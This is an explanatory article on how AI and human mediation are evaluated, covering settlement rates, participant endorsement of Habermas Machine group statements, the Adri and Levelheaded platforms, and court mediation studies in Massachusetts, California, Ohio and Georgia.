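# Agreement rates and participant endorsement as measures of AI mediation quality

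## How the success of a mediation is counted

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute by listening, asking questions, carrying messages and sometimes suggesting terms, but who cannot impose an outcome. In a trial or arbitration, by contrast, a judge or an arbitrator hired by the parties hears both sides and then decides. If mediation ends without a deal, which mediators call an impasse, the parties can still sue, arbitrate, drop the matter or go on quarrelling. Many courts send cases to mediation before trial, and community centres offer it to neighbours, families, landlords and tenants.

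AI mediators are systems that propose terms or send messages to the parties to help them agree. Harvard's Program on Negotiation says in *AI Mediation* that their use is not yet the norm but is gaining momentum.

People who run mediations, with or without software, mostly judge them by two scores. The agreement rate, which courts call the settlement rate, is the share of mediated disputes that end in a deal. Endorsement is a participant's rating or ranking of how much they agree with a statement or deal. Both scores measure the parties' approval, but mediation quality, meaning how well a mediation served the parties, includes much more.

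### What a mediator does

Much of a mediator's usefulness comes from the caucus, a private meeting with one side. Suppose a builder publicly demands $12,000 and his customer offers $6,000. In caucus, the builder may admit that he would take $8,000, and the customer that she would pay $10,000. Only the mediator then knows that a deal is possible. But because only the mediator hears both conversations, neither party can check whether the mediator pressed one side harder than the other.

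A facilitative mediator asks about the reasons for each demand and leaves the terms to the parties, while an evaluative mediator assesses the strength of each side's case or proposes terms. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (2025) describes an evaluative use of AI in which a model starts with a summary of the dispute and, through a series of prompts, lists the possible outcomes at trial, estimates the probability of each, calculates an expected value, and proposes a settlement figure for both sides to consider.

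If a claim for £50,000 has a 60% chance of success, the expected award is £30,000. If each side would also spend £8,000 on a trial and could not recover it, the claimant can expect to end up with £22,000 and the defendant to lose £38,000, so any settlement between those figures leaves both better off on average. This range depends on the 60% estimate. If the true chance is 40%, the range is £12,000 to £28,000, and a defendant who trusted the estimate and willingly paid £35,000 has made a bad bargain.

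The two styles often mix. Adri, a chatbot mediator from the New Hampshire company Dyspute.ai, makes the first settlement proposal but gives no opinion on who would win in court. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, mediation providers have asked for a rough score of a claim's strength, but Renee Jackson, the company's founder, has not added one because she fears parties would rely on it.

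### Two tasks for an AI mediator

One task for an AI mediator is to write a group statement that people with differing opinions can jointly accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, does this. Participants write short opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts several statements, and the participants rank them and criticise the top-ranked one. The system then drafts revisions, which the participants also rank. They do not sign the final statement or have to act on it.

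Suppose five people consider the voting-age question, with two in favour, two against and one undecided. The system returns a statement that young people deserve a real voice in decisions that affect them, and that any change to the voting age should come with better civic education. All five mark "agree", and the experimenter records full endorsement, even though the statement does not answer the question. The ratings also do not show whether the five people read "any change" in the same way, or whether they would have been as content with a sentence one of them wrote in two minutes. Rankings carry even less information, since the best of several poor drafts still comes first.

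The other task is to help two parties settle a dispute. Adri is a convenient example because its maker has described the procedure in detail. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party first chats privately with the software, then corrects a summary of its account before the summary goes to the other side. Adri proposes terms, and each party votes to accept or reject them and can tell Adri why in confidence. The parties may then react to further proposals or make direct offers, which Adri rewrites to remove hostile language. The process allows up to 15 proposals over seven days.

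Adri shows each party's vote to the other side. When human mediators put forward their own proposal, they usually have each party answer privately and reveal a "yes" only if both accept. With visible votes, a party that accepts while the other refuses has shown its opponent a figure it would settle for. Jackson told Mediation Magazine that the company was open with users about this, but showing votes may well affect who gains from the next round.

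A tenant, for example, wants back a $1,500 deposit from a landlord who says the flat needed repairs. In the third round both accept $900, and the operator counts a success. The operator would also count a success if the law entitled the tenant to the full sum, if she accepted because her new rent was due on Friday, if the landlord would have paid $900 after one stern letter, or if he never paid. If she had refused and won $1,500 in a small claims court, the operator would have counted a failure.

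### The parts of mediation quality

These examples point to five things that a good mediation should secure: informed consent, free consent, fairness, good terms and terms that last. An observer can't confirm any of them from the signed agreement alone. A signature is mainly evidence that the party expected the deal, as they understood it, to be better than refusing.

Consent is informed when a party understands the terms and has a reasonable idea of the alternatives, including what a court might award. Because Adri does no legal analysis, a tenant who knows nothing about deposit law will vote uninformed unless she learns about it elsewhere. Her click on "accept" doesn't show whether she understood her alternatives as well as a tenant who had consulted a lawyer.

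Consent is free when a party could have refused without threats or undue pressure. The pressure can come from the opponent, the mediator or a court trying to reduce its caseload, and the written agreement usually contains no record of it. People disagree about which pressure is undue, since a mediator who warns a party about the cost of a trial may be giving useful information or frightening them into a deal.

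Fairness covers both the terms of the agreement and how the mediator treated each side. Researchers use "procedural justice" for the parties' sense that they were heard and treated fairly, whatever the result. A questionnaire can measure that sense minutes after the signing, but it cannot establish that the mediator treated both sides evenly, because each party attended only its own private meetings (caucuses) with the mediator.

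Judging whether the terms were good requires comparing them with the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have become of the same dispute without the mediator, and with any better deal the parties may have missed. Deals can create joint gains, or value for both sides, when each side trades what it cares about less for what it cares about more. Perhaps the landlord wanted the flat empty a week early, and the tenant would have left early in exchange for her whole deposit. If nobody asked, they split the money and both sign, and no record shows the trade they missed.

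Durability is whether a deal is kept and the dispute stays resolved months or years later, so it cannot be observed on the day of signing.

### Why count approval at all

The strongest argument for using the parties' approval as a measure is that mediation gets its legitimacy from their freedom to say no. Morgan Tregenza, who founded the Denver mediation company Levelheaded, states the rule in a release from Resolution.inc (2026), the company's new platform: "Both sides say yes, or nothing happens." If an outside expert graded the terms, and mediators' reputations depended on the grade, mediators would have a reason to steer parties toward the expert's answer, which would give the expert a role like a judge's.

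Parties also know things that no grader knows, such as how much a quick end to the quarrel is worth to them or whether they must go on living next to each other. In some conflicts, any outside standard would be a political position. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that produced joint statements among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. The paper's own wording is deliberately neutral, so that any political position in it would come from the participants.

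Approval can also protect a smaller side if the organisers count it carefully. Konya and colleagues expected unequal numbers from each side, so one of the two rules by which they picked promising statements was max-min agreement. For a statement *s* and a set of groups *G*, the score is the lowest share of agreement in any group:

a_min(s) = min { a(s, g) : g in G }

If three groups agree at 95%, 90% and 60%, the statement scores 60%, however large the first group is. A simple average over all participants would let a large group outvote a small one.

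Agreement rates and participant ratings are also convenient to collect. A court already records how each case closes, so calculating a settlement rate takes almost no extra work. Developers of AI systems need many ratings quickly, and Tessler and colleagues report that one full round with the Habermas Machine, from opinions to final vote, takes about 15 minutes. A developer who wanted to know whether an agreement had lasted would wait months for each data point, and in most experiments participants don't make an agreement that they would have to keep.

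Approval is necessary for a good mediation, and the dispute is over how much more it shows about quality. If parties are well informed, free to refuse and able to foresee how the deal will work out, their approval is probably the best single sign of quality available. The further a mediation falls short of those conditions, the weaker their approval is as evidence of quality.

Approval is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people care about, and it is useful as long as the two move together. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once people or systems optimise for it. For example, a settlement rate may become much less informative once a court uses it to decide whether to renew mediators' contracts. AI makes this problem more pressing because developers can train directly on the score. The Habermas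 Machine's developers trained its reward model, which predicts human ratings and so selects the statement, on participants' own rankings. Such optimisation can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

### What operators publish

The figures that companies and project teams report for AI mediation are few, and all of them count approval or something close to it.

Levelheaded has one of the fullest sets of figures. According to Resolution.inc's release, the parent company's mediators have handled more than 3,000 cases since 2023, 81% of "cases that reached a mediation outcome" were resolved, and resolution took 12 days on average. The 81% describes a service that human mediators ran, and the company presents it as the experience behind the new software, not as the software's own record. It also excludes cases that never reached an outcome. If people opened 1,000 cases and 600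 reached an outcome, 81% would mean 486 agreements, or just under half of the cases opened. The release does not give the number of cases that dropped out.

The figure for the software is different. Both parties privately enter the terms they would accept, the platform looks for an overlap, and a deal becomes final only when both accept it. The company says more than half of agreements at one property management firm now close this way, with no human mediator. Because that is a share of agreements, it doesn't show how many disputes ended in impasse. The company also says these agreements close faster and with higher satisfaction on both sides, but gives no numbers. *Morgan Tregenza*, a profile by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, credits mediation with more satisfying and durable outcomes, but neither the 81% nor the 12 days measures durability.

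Dyspute.ai has published no settlement rate for Adri. Its launch release, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, includes praise from early testers, one of them a mediator who would want the tool "in my pocket all the time". Jackson told LawNext about a class exercise in which seven groups of students used a human mediator and seven used an AI one for the same invented dispute. Many of the students preferred the AI, but she did not say how many groups reached a deal. Mediation Magazine reports that pilot programmes have only begun to produce real case data. Simply Resolved, a British service, had completed one mediation, over a commercial debt, when a co-founder spoke to Legal Futures for *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service*. Law students had also carried out a dozen mock mediations.

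Konya and colleagues report the most striking agreement rate for group statements. More than 100 peacebuilders took part: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. The organisers collected statements, picked those likely to appeal across groups, and had a large language model (LLM) distil them. Human experts reviewed the result before a final vote. Every published statement, including five addressed to world leaders, had the support of at least 84% of each side. That is impressive in the middle of a war, but the participants already worked for peace. The organisers also chose the initial statements for their predicted agreement, so the high final agreement is partly a result of the procedure's design. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study and not research, with little opportunity for controlled comparison.

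### Three charges against the scores

Critics say that scores based on approval reward vague compromises, pressure on the parties and deals that do not last. Evidence from courts, community mediation and AI experiments can test each of these claims.

Critics object that a vague text can win approval by avoiding the point in dispute, as the voting-age statement did. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites several who fear that AI-written statements produce a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts of value. They agree that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them. They argue mainly from political theory, so whether endorsement favours vague text in practice remains to be shown.

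People accused human mediators of pressuring parties long before there were chatbots, and the same charge can be made against Simply Resolved's chatbot, Molly. Co-founder Henrietta Jackson-Stops told Legal Futures that Molly took a "gamified approach" to persuading parties to agree, urging those who were far apart to keep going and those who were close to make another bid. Such nudges may get people past posturing or wear down whichever party has less patience or money, and the agreement rate rises in both cases.

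The fragility criticism is that some deals counted as successes soon fall apart. The risk depends on the kind of deal. Adri lets parties pay through the platform, which should prevent the simplest failure, a one-off sum that never arrives. Payment software doesn't help with promises that run for months, such as repairs, instalments or a schedule for seeing the children, and the parties may no longer be keeping these by the following year.

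## What a participant's endorsement shows

In experiments with AI-written group statements, endorsement is usually one person's answer, on a seven-point scale, to a question such as "do you personally agree with this statement?" Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, and how much the answer shows about mediation quality depends on those reasons. The best evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, because its developers ran several controlled experiments with it and measured more than endorsement.

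### How opinions become a group statement

The system descends from one described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues set out to train a language model to write for a particular group, whereas most training on human feedback had aimed at the preferences of a typical user. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, who worked in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to tax unhealthy food, then rated the model's draft statements on two scales, one for agreement and one for quality of writing. The instructions asked people to judge quality regardless of whether they agreed.

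The researchers fine-tuned the language model (trained it further) on drafts that people had rated highly for quality, which taught it to write well without pushing it toward any one position. They used the agreement ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how strongly the writer of a given opinion would agree with a given draft. For a new question, the language model wrote 16 drafts, the reward model predicted every member's agreement with each one, and the system returned the draft with the highest score for the whole group.

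That group score depends on how the individual scores combine. If u_1 to u_n are the predicted scores of the *n* members, Bakker and colleagues used

W_α = [ (1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where α is zero or more (at α = 1 the formula becomes the *n*-th root of the product of the scores). With α = 0 this is the plain average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the least satisfied member matters. Suppose five people would give one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all give another draft 5. The average favours the divisive draft, by 6 to 5, while a very high α favours the other, by 5 to 2. In practice the choice of α made no reliable difference to how people rated the winning drafts. Selecting by the average had already raised the lowest rating in the group as well as the mean.

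The Habermas Machine replaced this sum with an election. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate, as Tessler and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on democratic deliberation. The main account of the newer system is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues. For each question, a group of about five people goes through these steps:

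1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, writes 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A personalised reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, going by that member's own opinion.
4. A voting rule counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots, and the winner becomes a group statement. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
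5. The members themselves rate and rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system drafts again with the critiques as extra input, the members rank the revisions, and each member finally chooses between the best first statement and the best revision.

To train the reward model, the researchers broke earlier participants' rankings down into pairs. For a particular person the model gives each draft *s* a score r(s), and the scores translate into the chance that this person prefers draft *a* to draft *b*:

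P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

When two drafts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring draft's chance to 73%. Because only the gap between the scores matters, the model learns which draft a person would like better. It could perfectly predict the ranking of someone who disliked every draft. Training also included a side task of predicting whether people had rated a draft as high in quality.

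The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins, and if no draft does, the rule compares chains of victories by the weakest victory in each. The method is useful here because near-copies do not split the vote. Suppose a group of five ranks four drafts, three of which are almost identical. Three members each put a different one of the similar drafts first and the fourth draft last, while the other two members put the fourth draft first. A count of first choices would elect the fourth draft with two votes, although most of the group ranked it last. Under the Schulze method, each of the similar drafts beats it by three to two, so one of them wins.

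The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did more than any other component to produce highly endorsed statements, according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. Because of this election, participants rate only texts that a model has already picked as likely to win their approval.

### The comparison with human mediators

For the main experiment, Tessler, Bakker and their co-workers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one participant in each group the mediator. The mediators received some training in writing group statements and a bonus, worth up to about half their base pay, for statements that the group preferred. They read the opinions and wrote a statement, but could not ask questions or persuade anyone through discussion. Because the experiment left out the critique round, they could not revise their statements either.

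Participants saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, with an odds ratio of 1.36. If half of the ratings for the human's statements were "agree" or higher, that ratio would put the machine's share at about 58%. Participants also rated the machine's statements higher for quality of writing, with a larger odds ratio of 1.54.

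Length explains some of this. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the humans' 105, even though the researchers had tried in several pilots to get the humans to write more. Length affected participants' rankings and both of their ratings. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The 56% share is not adjusted for length.

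The researchers then asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. The outsiders found the machine's text clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the opinion of whoever wrote it. Their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the text summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. The article's one-page summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but the detailed results support that only in that raters saw less of a writer's own opinion in the text.

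The machine therefore did somewhat better than paid amateurs who had a few minutes and one attempt. That is an achievement for a system that needs only seconds, but it doesn't show how an experienced mediator would have done. The 2022 system was compared with an even weaker human benchmark. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65% of the time, but the writers of those opinions were stating their own views and had no reason to seek agreement.

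The evidence on the critique round is stronger. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People tend to value what they have worked for, so they might have liked the revision only because they had written critiques. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rate two kinds of new statement, one from a version of the system that had received the critiques and one from a version that had not. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even when the researchers controlled for length, so endorsement does respond to what a statement contains.

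### What people thought afterwards

A participant can agree with a group statement without changing their mind about the question. To measure changes of mind separately, Tessler and colleagues asked people to rate a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the deliberation. Their index of group agreement is the gap between the shares of the group on each side. A group that splits three to two scores 20 points, one that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

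Group agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the rise amounts to roughly one switch for every five questions a group discussed. Someone who moves from neutral to the majority adds 20. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, a large increase, but about six groups in ten still had at least one member who was neutral or on the other side.

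A similar session with 372 people tested whether participants had moved simply because they learned what others thought. These people rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their group agreement did not change. This suggests that the group statement contributed to the earlier shift, beyond any effect of reading others' opinions.

But nobody in that control talked to anyone, and the Habermas Machine would replace talking in a citizens' assembly. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people prepared for a live discussion in one of three ways. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme members however they had prepared, and narrowed it most among those who had reflected with an AI tool. Human mediators may also do as well as the machine on this measure. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence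 in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's, although they call that analysis exploratory. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the article's supplement, reports that human and AI mediators raised group agreement by about the same amount.

People moved more often toward the majority than away from it. Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of rounds. The majority side gained members in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority side gained them in 20% to 26%. The group statements, however, moved toward the minority when they were revised. The researchers converted every opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and placed each on a line from "yes, I agree" to "no, I disagree". They then calculated which weighted mix of the majority's and minority's opinions would fall at the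 same point as the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revisions.

These weights are useful evidence that the system does not simply write down the majority's view, but they are rough. A person's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people had rated their own position, and an average weight does not guarantee influence to any particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) makes the second point and looks for a voting rule that would guarantee each minority some influence and let it avoid the statements it disagrees with most. The Schulze method has no such guarantee, because three predicted votes beat two however strongly the two object.

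The last experiment used a more representative group of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and covered nine questions. Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and group agreement rose again. There was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony, so participants were reacting to each other's existing knowledge and to the machine's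 wording.

Nobody knows how long these changes lasted. Participants rated their positions immediately before and after the deliberation rounds, and the article describes no later survey. The assembly ran over three weeks, but each session covered three new questions, and the article doesn't mention any return to earlier ones. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people who had never built trust by meeting would accept a proposal in the long term and help carry it out.

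### What "agree" can mean

Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example from their system, on whether to lower the speed limit. One participant said yes, citing pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The other two were mostly content with the current limits, although one wanted lower limits in some built-up areas. The group statement was that the current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. If the first participant had marked "somewhat agree", that rating could have meant at least four things.

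He may have meant "I hold this view", the plain sense of the question. Some evidence supports this reading. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further toward the rest of their group's initial views. But when Tessler and colleagues asked directly whether their views had changed, participants said no on 60% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group on 30%.

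The same survey asked which text best expressed the person's current view, and people chose the final group statement on 67% of rounds and their own original opinion on 33%. Together, these figures imply that on at least a quarter of rounds people reported no change in their view and still preferred the group's text to their own. Either the statement expressed their existing view better than they had, or it was vague enough to fit that view, and the ratings don't show which.

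He may instead have meant "this is a fair record of us". The statement accurately reported that two of the three people were broadly happy with the limits, and it included his concern about pollution. He could approve of it as a summary and still vote for lower limits. Tessler and colleagues offer this reading when discussing whether agreement is a desirable goal at all. They write that people may endorse a statement as a form of "settled disagreement" because they believe it came out of a fair process. The 2026 paper develops the idea, using "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it deeply. A useful statement might say only that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another.

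This is a good defence of the statements, but it weakens the case for endorsement as a measure of agreement. If people are endorsing a record of their differences, then 90% endorsement does not mean that 90% of them support a policy, and an organiser who reports it that way has misled the public. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous or use it to justify actions the group had not approved. The machine's lead over the human mediators would also be hard to explain if people endorsed statements mainly as fair summaries, because outside raters found the machine's summaries no fairer than the amateurs'.

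A third possibility is that an endorsement means the participant found the statement well written. The machine's lead over the humans was larger on quality than on endorsement, and its developers had trained it on text that people rated highly for quality. Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred their system's statements. They suggest that the statements may have been more sensible or better written, and that people may have confused quality with agreement when they filled in the two scales.

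The researchers ran a good test of whether style alone explained participants' endorsement. For some statements, the system silently left out one or two members' opinions. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale than members whose opinions were used, while the two groups' ratings of quality differed by only 0.10, which is within the margin of error. So people can distinguish how well a text is written from how well it reflects their views, at least to some extent. The 0.47 probably understates how much the statements depend on individual opinions, since an excluded member often shares views with someone the system included. In about half of all rounds, the whole group had been on the same side from the start.

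Finally, the participant may have meant "I can accept this, and I want to finish". Sessions lasted about an hour, participants were paid for their time, and no policy depended on the ratings. Post-session surveys summarised in the 2026 paper do suggest that people almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is unsurprising, since they faced no opponent and had nothing to lose by disagreeing.

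Inattention is easier to detect. Bakker and colleagues showed each draft twice, checked whether each person's two ratings matched, and discarded the 31% of participants in their evaluation whose ratings were too inconsistent. This is sensible in a laboratory, but it means that the published results describe only the more consistent participants, and the organisers of a real assembly could hardly discard a third of the members' votes.

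Trust in the author may affect the rating under any of these readings. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises an argument by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that people may have rated the process well because they thought it was objective, and that this belief may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Conversely, Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people may be less likely to endorse an offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. Researchers could test for these effects by showing identical text to different groups and telling some of them that a human wrote it.

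Other critics object more to making agreement the goal than to what the rating means. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overstates how desirable agreement is and reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. Zaghouani reports a similar point from a scholar named Volpe, who reads the philosopher Jürgen Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for good discussion rather than its purpose. Sætra's objection, the easiest to test, is that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more, so a group could score well while its members thought no better of each other. In post-session surveys, people often said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers him, but someone can learn what an opponent thinks without coming to respect them.

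The desire to finish matters much more in a dispute between two parties than in these experiments. A landlord and tenant who settle on $900 usually do so to avoid the expense and worry of carrying on, and seldom because they agree about deposit law. A rating they give a few minutes later will probably reflect some relief that the quarrel is over.

### Exit surveys after court mediation

Courts have long collected ratings of this kind by giving parties a questionnaire at the end of a mediation. Maiman (1997), in *An Evaluation of Selected Mediation Programs in the Massachusetts Trial Court*, studied nine programmes that parties entered voluntarily. Six handled small claims for free, using volunteer mediators, and the other three handled larger civil cases for a fee. He had 487 responses from the small claims programmes and 642 from the others.

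Parties were more satisfied with the process than with the outcome. In the small claims programmes, 92% to 100% were satisfied that the process was fair, and 70% to 80% were completely or mostly satisfied with the outcome. In the fee-charging programmes, the ranges were 89% to 94% for fairness and 51% to 71% for the outcome. The two ratings were highly correlated, so parties who disliked the outcome were also more likely to find the process unfair. It is therefore risky to treat a fairness rating as evidence of procedural justice independent of the outcome.

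Maiman also found that satisfaction depended on whether the parties had settled, not on the outcome they reported. If that pattern is general, a satisfaction score partly reflects the settlement rate. Suppose a programme satisfies 85% of parties who settle and 45% of those who do not. With a settlement rate of 60%, overall satisfaction is 69%. If the settlement rate rises to 80% for any reason, overall satisfaction rises to 77%, even though satisfaction within each group is unchanged. A manager who saw both scores improve might take the second as confirmation of the first.

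The link has innocent explanations. A reasonable offer makes a party more likely both to settle and to be pleased, and people who reach an impasse still face a lawsuit. But people who have just signed an agreement may want to believe they chose well. Maiman's study had no comparison group and cannot separate these explanations. It received at least one response in about 80% of the small claims cases and 63% of the others, so in some cases only one side may have answered.

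The AI experiments have a milder version of the same problem. Endorsement and the change in group agreement are not independent measures of success, because the people who endorsed a statement most also moved most toward their group, and both measures come from the same people in the same hour. Ratings by outsiders are more independent because the outsiders took no part in the discussion, and those ratings showed no advantage for the AI on fairness or the inclusion of minorities.

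Maiman's programmes scored much lower on specific questions than on general ones. Only 40% of small claims parties thought mediation had improved their relationship with the other side, compared with 23% to 43% in the fee-charging programmes. In the small claims programmes, 33% believed mediation had reduced their costs and 45% believed it had not, even though the service was free. In one fee-charging programme, only 20% of parties thought they had saved money. Lawyers in the fee-charging programmes were more positive, with 40% to 67% saying mediation had cut their clients' costs.

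## What an agreement rate shows

In Maiman's study, parties who had settled were more satisfied, so an exit survey partly measures whether the parties settled. The settlement rate depends on which cases and deals officials choose to count, so two honest officials working from the same files can publish very different rates, even though each case either closed with a signed agreement or did not.

### Counting cases and deals

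Between 2000 and 2003, five California courts ran pilot programmes that sent newly filed civil cases to early mediation. Anderson and Pi (2004), in *Evaluation of the Early Mediation Pilot Programs*, followed the larger cases filed in 2000 and 2001 through each stage. Mediation produced 3,668 settlements, which make three quite different rates:

| Cases counted | Number | Settlements as a share |
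|---|---|---|
| Eligible for referral | 23,792 | 15% |
| Referred to mediation | 9,166 | 40% |
| Mediated | 6,320 | 58% |

The evaluation reports the 58% figure first, which is the right one for someone about to start mediation. A court administrator who wants to know how much of the caseload mediation resolved needs the 15% figure.

Online services can narrow the count once more, to cases that the parties completed, as Levelheaded does with its 81%.

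The number of settlements is also open to interpretation. Of the 3,668 California settlements, the parties reached 3,215 at the mediation. Anderson and Pi counted the other 453 because the cases settled later "as a direct result" of it. In Los Angeles, these later settlements raised the rate from 35% to 49%. Counting them is reasonable, since a mediator may bring two sides close enough to settle by telephone the next week, but someone must judge what caused each settlement.

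Partial agreements raise a similar problem. *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2002) studied programmes in nine Ohio courts, where 45% of mediated cases reached a full settlement and 3% settled some of the issues. According to the mediators, another 41% made some progress and 12% made none. A court could report a rate of 45%, 48% or, if it counted any progress, nearly 90%. Partial settlements hardly matter in the Ohio figures, where many of the cases were injury claims about a sum of money, but they would matter in divorce cases. If a couple agree on the house and the pensions but not on where the children will live, a court could record a success, a failure or two-thirds of a success.

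Even the 45% depends on Wissler's choice to give each court equal weight, however many cases it had. Five courts offered mediation all year and settled 54% on average, while the other four held a "Settlement Week" once or twice a year and settled 34%. A different mix of courts would have produced a different average for Ohio.

### Which cases reach the mediator

Published settlement rates vary widely. Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed 27 studies of mediation in general civil courts. Most reported rates between 27% and 63%, with outliers as low as 13% and as high as 80%. In ten studies of small claims courts, most rates were between 47% and 78%, with outliers as low as 25% and as high as 95%.

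Better mediators may explain some of this spread. Two studies in the review found that mediators who had handled more cases settled a higher share of them. But cases also differ in ways unrelated to the mediator's skill. Several small claims studies found that settlement was more likely when the defendant admitted owing some of the money. In general civil cases, settlement was more likely when the parties' positions were closer at the start and when fewer parties were involved. A court that sends only cases like these to mediation will have a high settlement rate with almost any mediator.

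The California programmes show how selection can reverse a ranking. In Sonoma, parties volunteered and paid the mediator market rates, and 62% of the larger cases that were mediated settled. In San Diego, judges could order parties to mediate, though they considered the parties' wishes, and 58% settled. But only 28% of eligible cases entered Sonoma's programme, against 47% in San Diego. For every 100 eligible cases, mediation produced about 14 settlements in Sonoma and 19 in San Diego. Sonoma's figure may be somewhat higher, because its staff believed that some agreements to mediate had gone unrecorded.

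Fresno selected cases at random and did not screen them for suitability. Its agreement rate was 55%, and 40% of the cases it referred never reached a mediation session. Anderson and Pi think the other courts probably screened out some of the kinds of cases that dropped out or failed to settle in Fresno. If that is right, Fresno's rate may understate how good its mediators were. The same problem arises when a company compares an AI mediator with its human staff after giving the software simple debt cases and the staff family disputes.

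### What would have happened anyway

The main objection to agreement rates is that most civil cases settle before trial without a mediator. Wissler therefore argues in her Ohio study that the most relevant comparison for mediation is unassisted negotiation rather than trial. She cites, among other works, Frank Sander's 1995 article *The Obsession with Settlement Rates*.

What a mediation programme adds can be written as

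added settlements = N × (p_with − p_without)

Here N is the number of disputes sent to mediation, p_with is the share of them that settle at any time, in mediation or later, and p_without is the share that would have settled without mediation. The formula does not include the share that settled in the mediation session.

Suppose one programme takes 100 ordinary contract claims and settles 60 in mediation. Another 25 settle later, making 85, but 80 would have settled without mediation, so the programme has added five settlements. A second programme takes 100 disputes that have been stuck for years and settles 30, when only five would have settled otherwise. It has added 25 settlements, five times as many as the first, with half the agreement rate.

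Nobody can observe the same dispute with and without a mediator, so researchers have to compare mediated disputes with similar ones that were not mediated. In *Alternative Dispute Resolution in Civil Justice Systems*, Hartley (2002) compared 627 mediated cases in a Georgia county he calls "Mountain County" with 1,400 cases from the same courts that did not go to mediation. Mediation settled 34% of the cases sent to it. Eventually 68% of the mediated cases ended without a judge's decision, but so did 59% of the others.

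About 426 of the 627 cases settled, and at the unmediated rate of 59%, about 370 would have settled anyway. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the programme added about 56 settlements, roughly a quarter of the 213 or so (34% of cases) that the mediators could claim.

Even the 56 is doubtful, because Hartley's cases were not randomly assigned. The courts never sent more than 6% of their cases to mediation, and most of those were family disputes, so the mediated group may have differed from the rest in many ways. One sign of this is that 11.2% of mediated cases went to trial, against 5.4% of the others. Mediated cases could both settle and go to trial more often because judges decided a smaller share of them without a trial, about 21% compared with 36% of unmediated cases.

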